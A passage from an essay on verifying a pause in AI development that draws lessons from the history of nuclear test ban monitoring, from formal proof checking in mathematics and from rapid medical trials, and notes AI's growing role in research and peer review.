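Nuclear test verification is the closest precedent by subject, because scientists had to find out whether rival states could detect a forbidden activity on each other's territory. That field also produced a first answer quickly. In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. After seven weeks they agreed that about 170 posts on land and 10 on ships could identify most explosions down to about 5 kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb.

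The experts had very little evidence about underground explosions, most of it from a single American test in 1957. New American tests in October 1958 showed that underground explosions produced weaker signals than they had assumed, so a monitoring network would confuse many more earthquakes with small tests. In 1959 the physicist Albert Latter calculated that a state could make the signal up to 300 times weaker by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. Chemical explosions in a salt mine soon supported the idea, but nobody tried it with a nuclear device until 1966, when American scientists exploded a small one in a cavity left by an earlier test. The signal was about 70 times weaker than normal.

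These doubts shaped the treaty of 1963, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered up to three. Meanwhile, the American government paid for a large research programme in seismology and helped set up about 120 standard measuring stations around the world.

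In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, and American officials later accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. This was partly because the rock beneath the Nevada test site absorbs more of a seismic wave than the rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same size. Seismologists worked this out from a distance, but neither government let the other measure an explosion at its test site until 1988.

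A disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts in 1976 to design a system for sharing seismic data. The group ran worldwide trials in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995. In the first trial, countries mainly exchanged their measurements in short messages. By the third, stations were sending digital recordings to a central data centre almost continuously. Negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear tests began in 1994, and states signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996.

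The treaty provides for 170 seismic stations, about as many as the land posts that the experts proposed in 1958, so the first estimate of the network's size was close. It also provides for stations that monitor underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air and radioactive particles. Scientists spent the decades after 1958 learning what such a network could detect, how a state might evade it and how to share the results. Much of the delay was also political, since governments wanted to keep testing weapons. The treaty was still not in force in 2026, partly because the United States and China had signed but not ratified it.

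Researchers can test ways of monitoring AI much more cheaply than ways of monitoring nuclear explosions. A nuclear trial needed a bomb, but Gargiulo and Kulp could train models on a single chip whenever they liked, and Kimpson tried out their classifiers in the same year. Full-scale trials will be harder to arrange, because someone has to open a large data centre to outsiders. The American and Chinese governments would have to agree to something like the 1988 exchange for each side to test its instruments on the other's chips.

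Results on verifying an AI pause may also go out of date sooner than results on detecting nuclear tests. Seismologists could keep improving the same measurement from 1958 to 1996 because a kiloton is a fixed amount of energy. In AI, better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips that a dangerous training run needs, and each new chip has its own pattern of power use. Engineers would have to repeat some of their tests every few years to keep a monitoring system equally reliable.

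### Why mathematicians can check faster

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results. In that whole month, researchers released three of the pause studies counted here. Mathematicians can cope with output on OpenAI's scale if the proofs are in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step is explicit. A program called a proof checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from earlier results, so nobody has to trust the author, whether a person or an AI.

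People still have to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended and judge whether the result is worth knowing. A proof without a formal version needs a human referee. In Björk and Solomon's sample, mathematics papers took 8.2 months from submission to acceptance, longer than in any other field except business and economics. Contaldi cannot say how many of the extra mathematics papers of 2026 contain sound new results, because submission records show only that the papers were submitted.

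A proof checker could confirm the algebra in a pause study, but the conclusion also depends on facts about the world. In Gan's game between states, how long cooperation lasts depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. A proof checker could confirm that the result follows from whatever cost is assumed, but someone would have to build a monitoring system to find out the real cost. Koopmanschap and Barten would likewise need more images of data centres of known size, rather than more computing, to improve their estimate of the smallest data centre that satellites can find.

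In medicine, such factual claims can be tested quickly when people prepare for it. In March 2020 a French team reported that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine seemed to clear the coronavirus in a small group of patients. Eleven weeks later, researchers running the British RECOVERY trial announced that the drug did not help people in hospital, after comparing over 4,600 patients. The result came quickly because hospitals were already enrolling patients under a common plan and assigning treatments at random. Pause researchers have no comparable network of data centres where they could test a new monitoring method as soon as somebody proposed it.

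Even with such a network, some claims about a pause would be untestable, such as whether a Chinese or American government would still comply in the eighth year. Unlike a theorem, a finding about verification can also stop being true once it is published, because a state that plans to cheat can read the paper and prepare for the methods it describes.

AI can help check claims that rest on public data more quickly. For Contaldi's paper, an AI agent retrieved the arXiv records, did the statistics and wrote a complete draft in about 3.75 hours, with some 60 interactions with Contaldi. Contaldi estimates that the work would otherwise have taken at least a week. A similar agent could recount the pause studies, recalculate chip totals from Epoch AI's open databases, or run Gan's models with hundreds of different assumptions.

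Reviewers already use AI to assess papers, and not always openly. Contaldi cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for a major machine-learning conference in late 2025. Several of the pause studies went through review at similar conferences or workshops. An AI reviewer may well find a mistake in a derivation, but it has no more information about hidden chips than the researchers had.
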